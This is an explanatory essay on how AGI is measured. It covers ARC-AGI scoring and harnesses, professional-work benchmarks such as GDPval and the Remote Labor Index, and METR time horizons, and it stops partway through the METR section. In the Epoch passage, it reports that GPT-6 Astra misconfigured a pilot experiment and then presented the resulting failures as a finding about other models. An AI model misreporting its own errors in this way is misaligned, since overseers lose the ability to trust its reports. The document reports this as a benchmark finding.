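Because each puzzle has its own rule, memorising old answers doesn't solve new ones. Most AI systems stayed below 20% on ARC-AGI-1 until 2024, according to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). Scores then rose with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On ARC-AGI-2, the best verified commercial model in December 2025 was Claude Opus 4.5, at 37.6% (ARC Prize, 2025). A year later, the winning entry in ARC Prize's annual competition scored 91.25%, according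 to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

Some of this progress may reflect the kind of skill Chollet had warned about, which comes from large amounts of training data. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* says that ARC Prize believes something like this happened with both versions, intentionally or not. During one test, Google's Gemini 3 received grids of plain numbers with no mention of ARC, yet in its reasoning it called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. This is strong evidence that ARC puzzles were in the training data, though it doesn't show how many of Gemini's correct answers depended on them.

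Aguilera Briones warns that a definition tied to one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles. A result from the 2026 competition supports this. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, scored 35.69% on a public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Opus 4.5 scored about the same a year earlier on a different set of puzzles, but nobody would call the two models equally intelligent.

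### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 short games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. A model is told that it is playing a game and should win, but not how. It has to explore, work out what its actions do, guess what counts as winning and then plan.

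In the public game ls20, for example, the player steers a small block through a maze. Certain tiles change a symbol in the corner of the screen, and the player finishes the level by reaching a door when the symbol matches the one the door requires. Moving uses up energy, and the player loses one of three lives when it runs out. New players have to discover all of this by pressing keys. Random key presses win the first level about once in 355 attempts. ARC Prize aims to keep random play from winning a level more than once in 10,000 attempts, but it accepts the higher rate here because the first level is a tutorial.

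Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize reserves another 55, the "semi-private" set, for testing commercial models, and 55 more for its competition. The reserved games use different mechanics from the public ones so that practice on the public games helps as little as possible.

### How the score works

The score, called Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline. The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* gives this formula for a completed level *l*, where *h* is the baseline number of actions and *a* is the model's:

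*S*ₗ = min(1.15, *h*ₗ / *a*ₗ)²

Suppose the baseline for a level is 12 actions and a model takes 16. The ratio is 0.75, which squared is 0.5625, so the model scores 56%. It loses almost half the credit for taking a third more actions than the baseline. It would score 25% if it took 24 actions, and zero if it didn't finish the level.

The score for a game with *n* levels, of which the model completes the first *k*, is

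*E* = min[(1 + … + *k*) / (1 + … + *n*), (1 × *S*₁ + 2 × *S*₂ + … + *n* × *S*ₙ) / (1 + … + *n*)]

Later levels count for more because they are harder. In a game with five levels, the last is worth 5/15 of the score and the first 1/15. The first term in the brackets stops very fast play on early levels from making up for unfinished later ones. A model that completes the first four of five levels can score at most 10/15, or about 67%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

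The report's formula applies the 1.15 limit before squaring, which would allow a level score of 1.32. But its text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both limit the level score itself to 1.15. The two versions give different results only when a model needs at least 7% fewer actions than the baseline.

The score counts only actions in the game. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that internal computation is not counted, so a model can try out thousands of moves in its reasoning before making one. The score also doesn't adjust for training. If two models play identically, they get the same score even if one trained on a million similar games and the other on none, though by Chollet's definition the second would be far more intelligent. ARC Prize tries to limit this problem by keeping most games secret and making them unlike the public ones.

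### The people behind the baseline

ARC Prize recruited members of the public in San Francisco and paid them about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. At least ten people tried each public game, all seeing it for the first time, and a game qualified if at least two of them completed it. The baseline for each level is the upper median number of actions among those who finished that level. If four people out of ten finished, the third-lowest count sets the baseline. Because the baseline excludes people who didn't finish, it is better than the typical participant's performance.

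The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games is therefore easy to misread. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145 (42%) ended in a complete solution. All ten people who tried one game solved it, while only two of the fourteen who tried another did. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the same records that the average tester would have scored 48%.

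The forum commenter momom2 calls the contrast between "100% human-solvable" and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its measures to get a striking result. This is a fair criticism of the headline, because the 100% is the share of games that at least two people completed, whereas the AI figure measures efficiency on every level. But even on the same scale, the average tester scored 48%, far above the best model at launch.

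The scoring rule may have understated the models' abilities. A model that finished only the first level of every five-level game, using three times the baseline number of actions, would score 1/9 × 1/15, or 0.7%. A score below 1% could therefore mean that a model had learned nothing or that it had slowly learned the easiest part of every game.

ARC Prize corrected its scoring on 14 April, within weeks of the launch. It changed the baseline from the second-best player to the median. In at least one game, an unlucky early choice could put the lowest number of actions out of reach, so a fast run might reflect luck more than reasoning. ARC Prize also raised the limit on a level score from 100% to 115%. Under the old limit, a player who fell short of the baseline on one level could not reach 100% overall, even by beating it by a wide margin on every other level. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*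 (2026) lists new versions of 15 public games on the same date.

The two scoring changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI, so they contributed little to the later jump in models' results. They may matter more near the top of the scale. If the second-best player needed 10 actions and the median player 13, a model that also took 13 would have scored 59% under the old rule and 100% under the new one. A score of 100% is therefore somewhat easier to reach than when ARC Prize launched the benchmark.

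### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

The table shows results on the semi-private games. The standard harness is ARC Prize's own minimal software, which is the same for every model. A provider's adapter uses memory features that the model's developer designed.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, the best at launch | 0.5% | Not reported |
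| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | Not reported |
| December report | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 79%. Faisal, writing after ARC Prize published its annual results in December, gives 81.2%. Either score was the highest on the standard harness.

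GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state of play. This is close to how people form theories about a game after first pressing keys at random.

### What a model can keep between moves

According to OpenAI's July article, the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each action. The model's past moves and the brief notes that went with them stayed in the record, but the plans and ideas behind them did not. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

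OpenAI's version kept Sol's private reasoning from one move to the next and, when the conversation grew too long, replaced the older material with a summary, a step OpenAI calls compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize now publishes results from both types of harness and labels them separately. It describes the standard harness as one that carries forward whatever notes the model keeps. The adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning and allows compaction. Astra's best run with the adapter also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098 for its best standard run, because it solved the games with less repeated work. Both runs exceeded the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy. Under that policy, scores come from a single run, so the difference between 99.9% and 100% is probably meaningless.

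### Which score measures the model?

Constantin (2026) argues for the lower score in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. With its reasoning effort set to none, Astra still scored 96.7% in OpenAI's adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness. The software around the model affected the score more than reasoning effort did. Supporters of the standard harness can add that it tests every company's model under the same conditions, and that a developer's own software might contain human ideas about how to play.

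A harness, the software people build around a model, can raise its score. The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* describes one from Duke University that raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game. On another game, Opus scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize concluded that such software reflects its designers' ingenuity, and that a real AGI would not need that kind of help.

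Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) went further in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* with a harness called Schema. It has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan moves. Two Claude models together reached about 99% on the public games in July, when the best verified score on the semi-private set was 7.8%. The 99% score is somewhat inflated because the researchers reran low-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the better score for each. But the result shows that models could do the reasoning the games required once people gave them a good method.

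The competition entries are further evidence of how much the software around a model can do. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, using an openly available model on a single graphics card. Its agents keep files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts, which they can consult later.

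Unlike these systems, OpenAI's adapter contains nothing specific to games. OpenAI says it trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, as they do in ChatGPT and in its programming product, Codex. Removing that reasoning after every move tests the model in a condition that hardly any customer would choose. ARC Prize's human testers could also remember their thoughts from one move to the next.

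The adapter score seems to be the better measure of whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game as efficiently as a person. The adapter supplied memory but no strategy, so the winning ideas must have come from the model. The 96.7% at zero effort suggests that Astra gained far more from remembering its progress than from thinking longer before each move, which doesn't undermine the adapter score.

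The standard score is more useful for comparing companies' models. It also tests a real skill, which is writing notes good enough to continue from. Gemini 4 Argon was about 20 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard harness but only 2.5 points behind when each used its own developer's adapter. ARC Prize similarly says that the harnesses "answer different evaluation questions".

Comparing scores from different harnesses is a mistake. Constantin notes that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. On that harness, scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still about an eightfold increase in less than two months.

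Whether Astra's 62.7% is better than an average person's score depends on whether the semi-private games are harder than the public ones. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scores 48% on the public set. The technical report calls the semi-private games harder, which would put the average person below 48% on them and well below Astra. However, ARC Prize's later testing policy says the public games are harder. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the public games (13.3%) than on the semi-private ones (7.8%), which supports the technical report, but this is weak evidence because it comes from only one model.

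*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that scores on the games depend on perception (how well a model makes sense of a grid of numbers) rather than on planning. The technical report says that perception did not hold models back, because Opus 4.6 could nearly master a game with the right harness while receiving the same kind of grid. But a harness that runs code on the grid may also help the model see what is in it, which weakens the report's argument.

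### Why a perfect score is not enough for ARC Prize

ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers any skill that a person can acquire, but ARC-AGI-3 tests only a few. Its games are small, silent and turn-based, and ARC Prize designed each one to take a person no more than about 20 minutes. A perfect score shows that a model can explore an unfamiliar environment, work out its rules and reach a goal as efficiently as the people in the baseline, but not that it could learn to teach a class or pick up the unwritten rules of a new workplace over several months.

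A model's failure is more informative than its success. If ordinary people can learn something in minutes and a model can't, the model does not meet the definition, whereas success only removes that counterexample. The technical report accordingly says that the ARC-AGI series measures the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, and that new versions will be needed as models improve.

ARC Prize had said most of this before Astra's result, although it can look like moving the threshold each time a model reaches it. The technical report, published five months earlier, calls the gap "definitionally a moving target". In January 2026, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) described the coming benchmark as a way to identify what was still necessary for AGI. Chollet had been more direct in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model did well on ARC-AGI-1, writing in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*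 that passing the test did not amount to achieving AGI.

ARC Prize has consistently denied that its test can prove AGI, but its April 2026 article on human performance encouraged people to treat the test as more decisive. ARC Prize opens the article by saying that AGI is here "when a system can learn like a human", then states that AGI has not arrived and calls the human data "the receipt". If people's lead in these games was proof that AGI did not exist, readers could reasonably expect the end of that lead to count as evidence that AGI had arrived.

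According to Chollet's 2024 article, AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This gives the moving target a stopping point and resembles the search phase of Legg's test for minimal AGI. But Chollet sets no time limit on the search, so a sceptic can always say that the next benchmark will include such tasks, and the target might never be reached.

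Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 and focus it on the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas. If members of the public can solve those tasks in a few minutes, the new test will still follow Chollet's rule. But if the tasks require originality that few people have, ARC Prize will be comparing AI with exceptional people instead of ordinary ones, a standard closer to Legg's full AGI than to minimal AGI. Either standard could fit the definition, since "any skill a human can" acquire could refer to an ordinary person or an exceptional one.

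## Paid work: comparing models with experienced professionals

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The company's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser wording, "generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither work nor autonomy. In 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles that give AGI less prominence, according to heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). The Charter's definition is still the most useful one for measurement, because each of its phrases implies something that a test would have to include.

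### The Charter, phrase by phrase

"Highly autonomous" rules out a system that needs a person to plan the job, supply missing facts and repair the result. Testers would have to give the system a goal instead of a list of steps, let it run for as long as the work takes, and count how often someone steps in. The phrase doesn't specify how much help is too much, but a fair test would allow the questions that a competent employee would ask.

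People who already do the work for a living are the obvious reference group for "outperform humans". Read literally, the phrase excludes ties, but it doesn't specify whether a system must do better work or could also qualify by doing equally good work at a lower price.

The phrase "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's Charter is hard to measure because "most" could refer to occupations, hours or wages. Suppose a system outperforms everyone only in a group of well-paid office jobs that employ 40% of workers and bring in 60% of wages. It would meet the definition if testers weighted jobs by wages, but not if they weighted them by number of workers. The Charter doesn't exclude physical work, so a system without a body could qualify only if desk work made up most of the total.

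吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("What would count as AGI really arriving?"), finds the same three conditions in the definition and notes that they don't include consciousness, emotion or human-like thinking. No existing benchmark tests all three at once.

### GDPval: blind comparison with a professional's work

OpenAI's own benchmark for paid work is *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Within each sector, the researchers chose the mainly digital occupations that earned the most in total wages. An occupation counted as mainly digital if GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its tasks as digital, weighted by factors such as importance and frequency. The 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, while all American wages total more than $10 trillion, so even a perfect score in every occupation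 would fall well short of "most" work by that measure.

The researchers then recruited professionals with at least four years' experience in their occupation (14 on average) and a record of promotion and management. These experts wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, each consisting of a request, any reference files, and the finished product. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a price quote as a spreadsheet, using a price list and international health standards.

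For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation read the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took over an hour. The blinding was imperfect, since Grok sometimes referred to itself by name and Claude often wrote in the first person. Two graders agreed only 71% of the time. Disagreement like this tends to pull win rates towards 50%, which makes both weak and strong models look closer to the professionals' level than they are.

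The win rate is the share of comparisons in which graders prefer the model's work, and researchers often add ties to it. In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. It did especially well on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review published by the research organisation Epoch AI.

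Counting ties along with wins raises the score that represents parity. If a model and a professional are equally good and graders call a tie in a share *t* of comparisons, each side wins (1 − *t*)/2 of them, so the model wins or ties (1 + *t*)/2. With 14% ties, parity is 57% rather than 50%. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of comparisons and lost 26%, so it won or tied 74%. On these tasks, it did "outperform humans" in the Charter's sense. The professionals were probably better than the median member of their occupation, which makes the result more impressive.

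OpenAI does not appear to have published a GDPval win rate for GPT-6 Astra. The launch tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* have no row for it, and AGI Society did not include one when it listed Astra's results in September. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Astra on GDPval tasks and found that it took 24 turns per task, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. But the firm's version of the test compares models with one another rather than with human work, so it doesn't give a win rate against professionals.

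The omission is weak evidence about Astra's ability. In the original study, each model's score came from 1,980 comparisons, nine for each of 220 tasks, and each comparison took over an hour. A company might reasonably decide not to do that much work for a test that its older models were already winning.

### From a deliverable to a job

GDPval tasks omit much of what makes a job difficult, because someone has already decided what needs doing, gathered the files and written clear instructions. The model answers once and gets no feedback from the client. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that need a lot of unwritten knowledge, private personal data, a company's own software, or communication with other people. A model that wins half of its comparisons with professionals may be as good as they are at writing reports. The win rate doesn't show whether it could find out which report the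 client needs, get the figures from a reluctant finance department, or notice that last month's report was wrong.

In one experiment, the researchers tested a small part of this gap by cutting the instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

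Checking the work also takes time. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the expected time for a task as

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

where *M* is the model's working time, *R* the time an expert needs to review the result, *w* the model's win rate, and *H* the time the expert would need to do the task alone. The last term is there because the expert redoes the work whenever the model's version isn't good enough. On average, *H* was 404 minutes and *R* was 109. GPT-5 was about 90 times faster than a person, so *M* was only four or five minutes. With a win rate of 39%, the whole process took about 360 minutes, and a speed advantage of 90 to 1 shrank to 1.12 to 1.

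A rate of 74% would make the process a little under twice as fast as working alone, if nothing else changed. Even a model that never lost would make it only about 3.6 times as fast, because someone would still spend 109 minutes checking the work. The formula somewhat understates the model's benefit, since a real user would correct the instructions and try again, and managers review human work too. But autonomy still needs its own test, because most of the remaining saving depends on whether people can safely stop checking.

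The main reason to keep checking a model's work is that it occasionally fails badly. When other experts rated the GPT-5 work that had lost to a professional's, they most often called it usable but weaker. They judged about 3% of it catastrophic, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. If GPT-5 lost about 60% of comparisons, these failures made up nearly 2% of all its work. A firm that used it unchecked on 250 tasks a year could have expected four or five of them. Nobody rated the professionals' work in the same way, so the study doesn't show how much safer it was.

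Epoch AI has since tested models on its own staff's regular work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees, but none of the completed tasks was acceptable without revision. In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment and set the limit on the tested models' output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then reported these failures as a finding about those models.

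Hong and colleagues warn against reading 65% as two-thirds of the way to automation, because the criteria that models don't yet meet may be the harder ones. They also dropped the task of making a basic chart from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Epoch now partly automates that step. A job can lose tasks in this way for years while a person remains responsible for it. Brand and Burnham similarly expect high benchmark scores to mean that professionals spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking.

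### The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept it?

Freelance work comes closer to a complete job, because the client often wants one finished project and has no other relationship with the worker. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built from 240 such projects. The researchers came from the data company Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, which also led work on the AGI score.

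Most of the projects came from freelancers on the platform Upwork, who sold the researchers work they had already done for clients, along with the original brief and files. The researchers recruited 358 freelancers, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the platform. The projects had taken a mean of 28.9 hours (median 11.5) and cost a mean of about $633. One project was to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features. Another was to arrange "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments.

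Evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether it fulfils the brief at least as well and whether a "reasonable client" would accept it. Three evaluators judge each project, and the majority decides. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate. Evaluators agreed on 94.4% of these judgements, far more than GDPval's graders did, probably in part because most of the AI work was obviously bad. Early failures included eight-second videos when the client had asked for eight minutes, and houses whose appearance changed from one picture to the next.

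The best automation rate at the launch in October 2025 was 2.5%, by an agent called Manus. The projects it completed were cheaper than average, worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. Anyone who applies the Charter's phrase "economically valuable" to this benchmark has to choose whether to count projects or add up their value.

In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a new best rate of 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Fable 5's rate was first published as 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the testers had evaluated only 218 of the 240 projects when the American government restricted access to the model. Fable 5 also tops the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, which has no entry for GPT-6 Astra.

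Part of the increase came from better test conditions. Early agents had a budget of $30 per project and, according to Brand and Burnham, one hour. The July agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others. But these changes can't explain the whole increase, since Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 in a similar setup.

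The testers also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. They adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models, then applied it to new ones. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom that didn't match its 3D model. To catch that, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right software and inspect it, which is the kind of work the models do badly. Automated grades for complex work therefore need human checks with each new generation of models.

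### Agents' Last Exam and AutomationBench

Two other benchmarks avoid human graders and AI judges where possible. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) has 1,490 tasks from 55 fields of digital work. More than 250 experts helped collect them, submitting projects that had taken them days or weeks. Each project had to have a result that a program could check. Recreating an existing game would qualify, because a program can compare the maps and characters with the original's, but "Design a game with monsters" would not.

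Many tasks apply a pass-or-fail condition and then score quality. In a manufacturing task, the agent gets zero if the cutting tool collides with anything, however accurate the rest of its plan. Many tasks allow partial credit, so Sun and colleagues report both a mean score and a full-pass rate, the share of tasks with full marks. They divide the public tasks into three tiers. The table shows results for GPT-5.5 running in Codex, the strongest combination in the paper.

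| Tier | Full-pass rate | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Near-Term, partly within reach of current agents | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Full-Spectrum, at least one task from every field | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Last-Exam, the hardest tasks | 0.0% | 11.2% |

Its full-pass rate across all tiers was 24%. Sun and colleagues also classified the failures of an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. About three-quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, which they attribute to a lack of specialist knowledge.

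OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, but didn't specify whether this is a full-pass rate or a mean score. The same table lists Claude Fable 5 at 48.7%. In the original paper, Fable 5 had a full-pass rate of 22%, and its mean scores in the three tiers average about 40%. OpenAI's figure for Fable 5 is closer to the mean score, so Astra's 59.3% is probably a mean score too. If so, Astra completed considerably fewer than 59.3% of the tasks in full. The scores measure how close an agent comes to one expert's solution and don't show how another professional would have done.

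AutomationBench tests whether AI agents can do routine administrative work across a company's software. *Introducing AutomationBench* explains that Zapier, which sells tools for linking business applications, first built the test to choose models for its own products. A task might involve a customer database, an inbox, a calendar and a chat program. The agent has to find the right way to access each one, follow a policy document and enter the correct data in each, according to *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026). Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* explains that a program, rather than an AI judge, then checks the final records against fixed criteria. Astra scored 41.4%, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, scored 18.1%.

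A variant of the test by Artificial Analysis (2026) gives much higher scores. It counts the share of objectives that a model completes without breaking any rules, instead of using Zapier's measure. Fable 5 scored 48.6% on this variant and 17.4% in OpenAI's table. Counting objectives instead of whole tasks can produce a gap this large. If each task has ten objectives and a model has an independent 90% chance of meeting each one, it meets 90% of the objectives on average but completes only about 35% of the tasks.

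Rule-breaking also lowers scores. In more recent results from Artificial Analysis, Gemini 4 Neon completed 94% of objectives but scored 79.3% once violations counted against it. An employer would probably care more about the second figure, since sending every invoice doesn't make up for sharing confidential prices with a few customers.

### Why the scores disagree

Depending on the benchmark, a reader could conclude that AI beats professionals on three-quarters of tasks or fails at five-sixths of them. The benchmarks differ in what the model receives and in what counts as acceptable output.

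| Benchmark | Time a person needs | Instructions | Output | A result passes if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 7 hours on average | Full context in the request | Mostly office documents | An expert prefers it to a professional's work or calls a tie |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours on average | The client's brief and all necessary files | Mostly 3D models, video, audio and designs | It matches the freelancer's work and a client would accept it |
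| Agents' Last Exam | Days or weeks for the original project | A task description and input files | Files from specialist software | A program finds it close enough to the expert's version |
| AutomationBench | Not stated | A request and a policy document, with records to find | Changes to business records | The final records meet fixed criteria |

Task length doesn't consistently predict how well models do. On GDPval, win rates fall as tasks get longer, but on the Remote Labor Index, models succeed about as often on long projects as on short ones. This weakens the case for measuring ability by "time horizons", the length of task that a model can complete. Models failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to finish some that take a person hours. Brand and Burnham also reviewed APEX-Agents, a set of tasks from banking, consulting and law that take only two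 hours on average. The best score there in February 2026 was 30%, far below GDPval's 74%. The APEX-Agents tasks were designed to be hard for models and surrounded with irrelevant files, so length wasn't the main difficulty.

The type of output explains more of the gap between the benchmarks. GPT-5.2 won or tied 71% of comparisons on GDPval at its highest effort setting, but automated only 2.5% of Remote Labor Index projects at medium effort. The effort setting can hardly account for a difference that large. Models are much better at text and spreadsheets than at video and 3D design, and the index contains a lot of visual work because evaluators had to be able to judge the results on a web page. It excludes some work that models do well, such as back-end programming. Its low rates therefore understate how much of the whole freelance market AI could handle, while GDPval's rates are high partly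 because it concentrates on documents.

The standard of acceptance matters just as much. The table shows results for a single model, Claude Fable 5.

| Benchmark and scoring | Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index, projects that a client would accept | 15.8% |
| AutomationBench, Zapier's criteria | 17.4% |
| Agents' Last Exam, tasks with full marks | 22.0% |
| AutomationBench, objectives completed without violations | 48.6% |
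| Agents' Last Exam, OpenAI's table (probably a mean score) | 48.7% |

The scores on the three stricter measures are within about six points of one another, and those on the two more generous ones are almost identical. Some of this agreement is luck, since the tasks have little in common. But Fable 5's score depended more on whether partial credit counted than on whether the task was designing jewellery or updating a customer database. Complete success is the better measure for the Charter's definition, because work that someone else has to finish isn't highly autonomous.

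吴 instead concludes from Astra's results that the model does well where rules are clear and answers are checkable, and often fails where processes are long and goals vague. The first part of this doesn't fit these benchmarks well, because programs check the answers in both AutomationBench and Agents' Last Exam, yet Astra did much worse on them than on mathematics. Checkable answers make a task easier to grade and to train on, but a model can still fail because it lacks knowledge of the field or misses a line in a policy document.

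### Price, trust and law

Some economists and engineers would object that none of these benchmarks measures economic value, because a customer's decision depends on more than a model's ability. A small business might choose a mediocre logo for $5 over a good one for $200, though evaluators for the Remote Labor Index would mark the cheap one as a failure. A hospital might refuse a system that reads scans better than its staff if no insurer will cover it. The law may also require a licensed person to sign the result.

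The Charter's threshold also shifts as prices fall. If AI does a kind of work for almost nothing, that work soon has little market value, and "economically valuable work" comes to mean whatever AI still can't do. A system could take over one occupation after another without ever outperforming people at most of the work that remained valuable. Mazeika and colleagues point out that clerks who once did calculations by hand moved on to work that calculators couldn't do. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, raises the same issue about the July results, comparing the growth of AI's abilities with the growth of people's comparative advantage, the work at which they remain relatively better.

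The freelance market already appears to be changing. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from 2021 to early 2026. After ChatGPT appeared, demand fell by about 7% in the kinds of work most exposed to language models. Freelancers' hourly rates became better predictors of who got hired, while their education, job history and ratings became worse ones. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects on the platform have larger budgets and involve more hours. Most of the period that Siddiq and Zhang studied came before any agent could complete 5% of the Remote Labor Index. If AI caused the fall in demand, it did so without replacing freelancers on whole projects, so economic impact is a poor guide to whether a system meets the Charter's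 definition.

Researchers can deal with the price problem by fixing the list of work and its prices at a certain date, as statisticians do when they measure inflation. Mazeika and colleagues already do this with "autoflation", the percentage by which AI reduces the cost of completing a fixed set of projects. Legal restrictions are easier to exclude, as Morris and colleagues do in their capability levels. If they were included, a change in licensing rules could change whether a system counts as AGI. Measuring AGI by profit, as the $100 billion test in OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft reportedly did, makes the result depend on all of these outside influences again.

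Trust is harder to separate from ability. Some distrust is prejudice or habit, but much of it is a reasonable response to rare, serious errors that are hard to spot. A system that reliably detected its own mistakes would be more capable as well as more trusted, and would need less checking.

Testing models directly on work is useful because other evidence poorly predicts how well they will do it. Astra scored 96% on GPQA Diamond's PhD-level science questions but 41.4% on office administration. Waiting for economic data is also impractical. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread after their invention, so a system could meet the Charter's definition long before its effects appeared in national statistics.

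Existing tests could come closer to the Charter's definition if researchers gave a system whole jobs for several months and had a professional do the same jobs, with both kept anonymous. The jobs would be chosen in proportion to the wages they pay. Both the system and the professional could ask colleagues questions, and testers would record every correction. Such a trial would be slow and expensive, and a new model would probably replace the one under test before the trial ended. But it would measure the parts of a job that a benchmark's designers normally complete before the model starts, including finding out what needs to be done.

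## Task length: how much expert working time a model can replace

Trials that last for months can't keep up with new models. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has a quicker way to estimate how much of an expert's work a model can take over. Its researchers time skilled people on tasks that take from a second to more than a day, then give models the same tasks. From the results, they estimate how long a task takes people when a model succeeds at it half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure as the 50% time horizon. The paper put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

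The hours describe how long the task takes a person, not a model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Time horizons appeal to forecasters because, unlike exam scores, they have no maximum. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called the time horizon the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI, as even Transformer's critical article *Against the METR graph* notes.

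### How METR calculates a horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model. They have about five years' relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. When METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own checks of the task.

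The model then makes six attempts at each task. The original study used about eight, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. A program scores the attempts, and reviewers look for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length. One way to write the curve is

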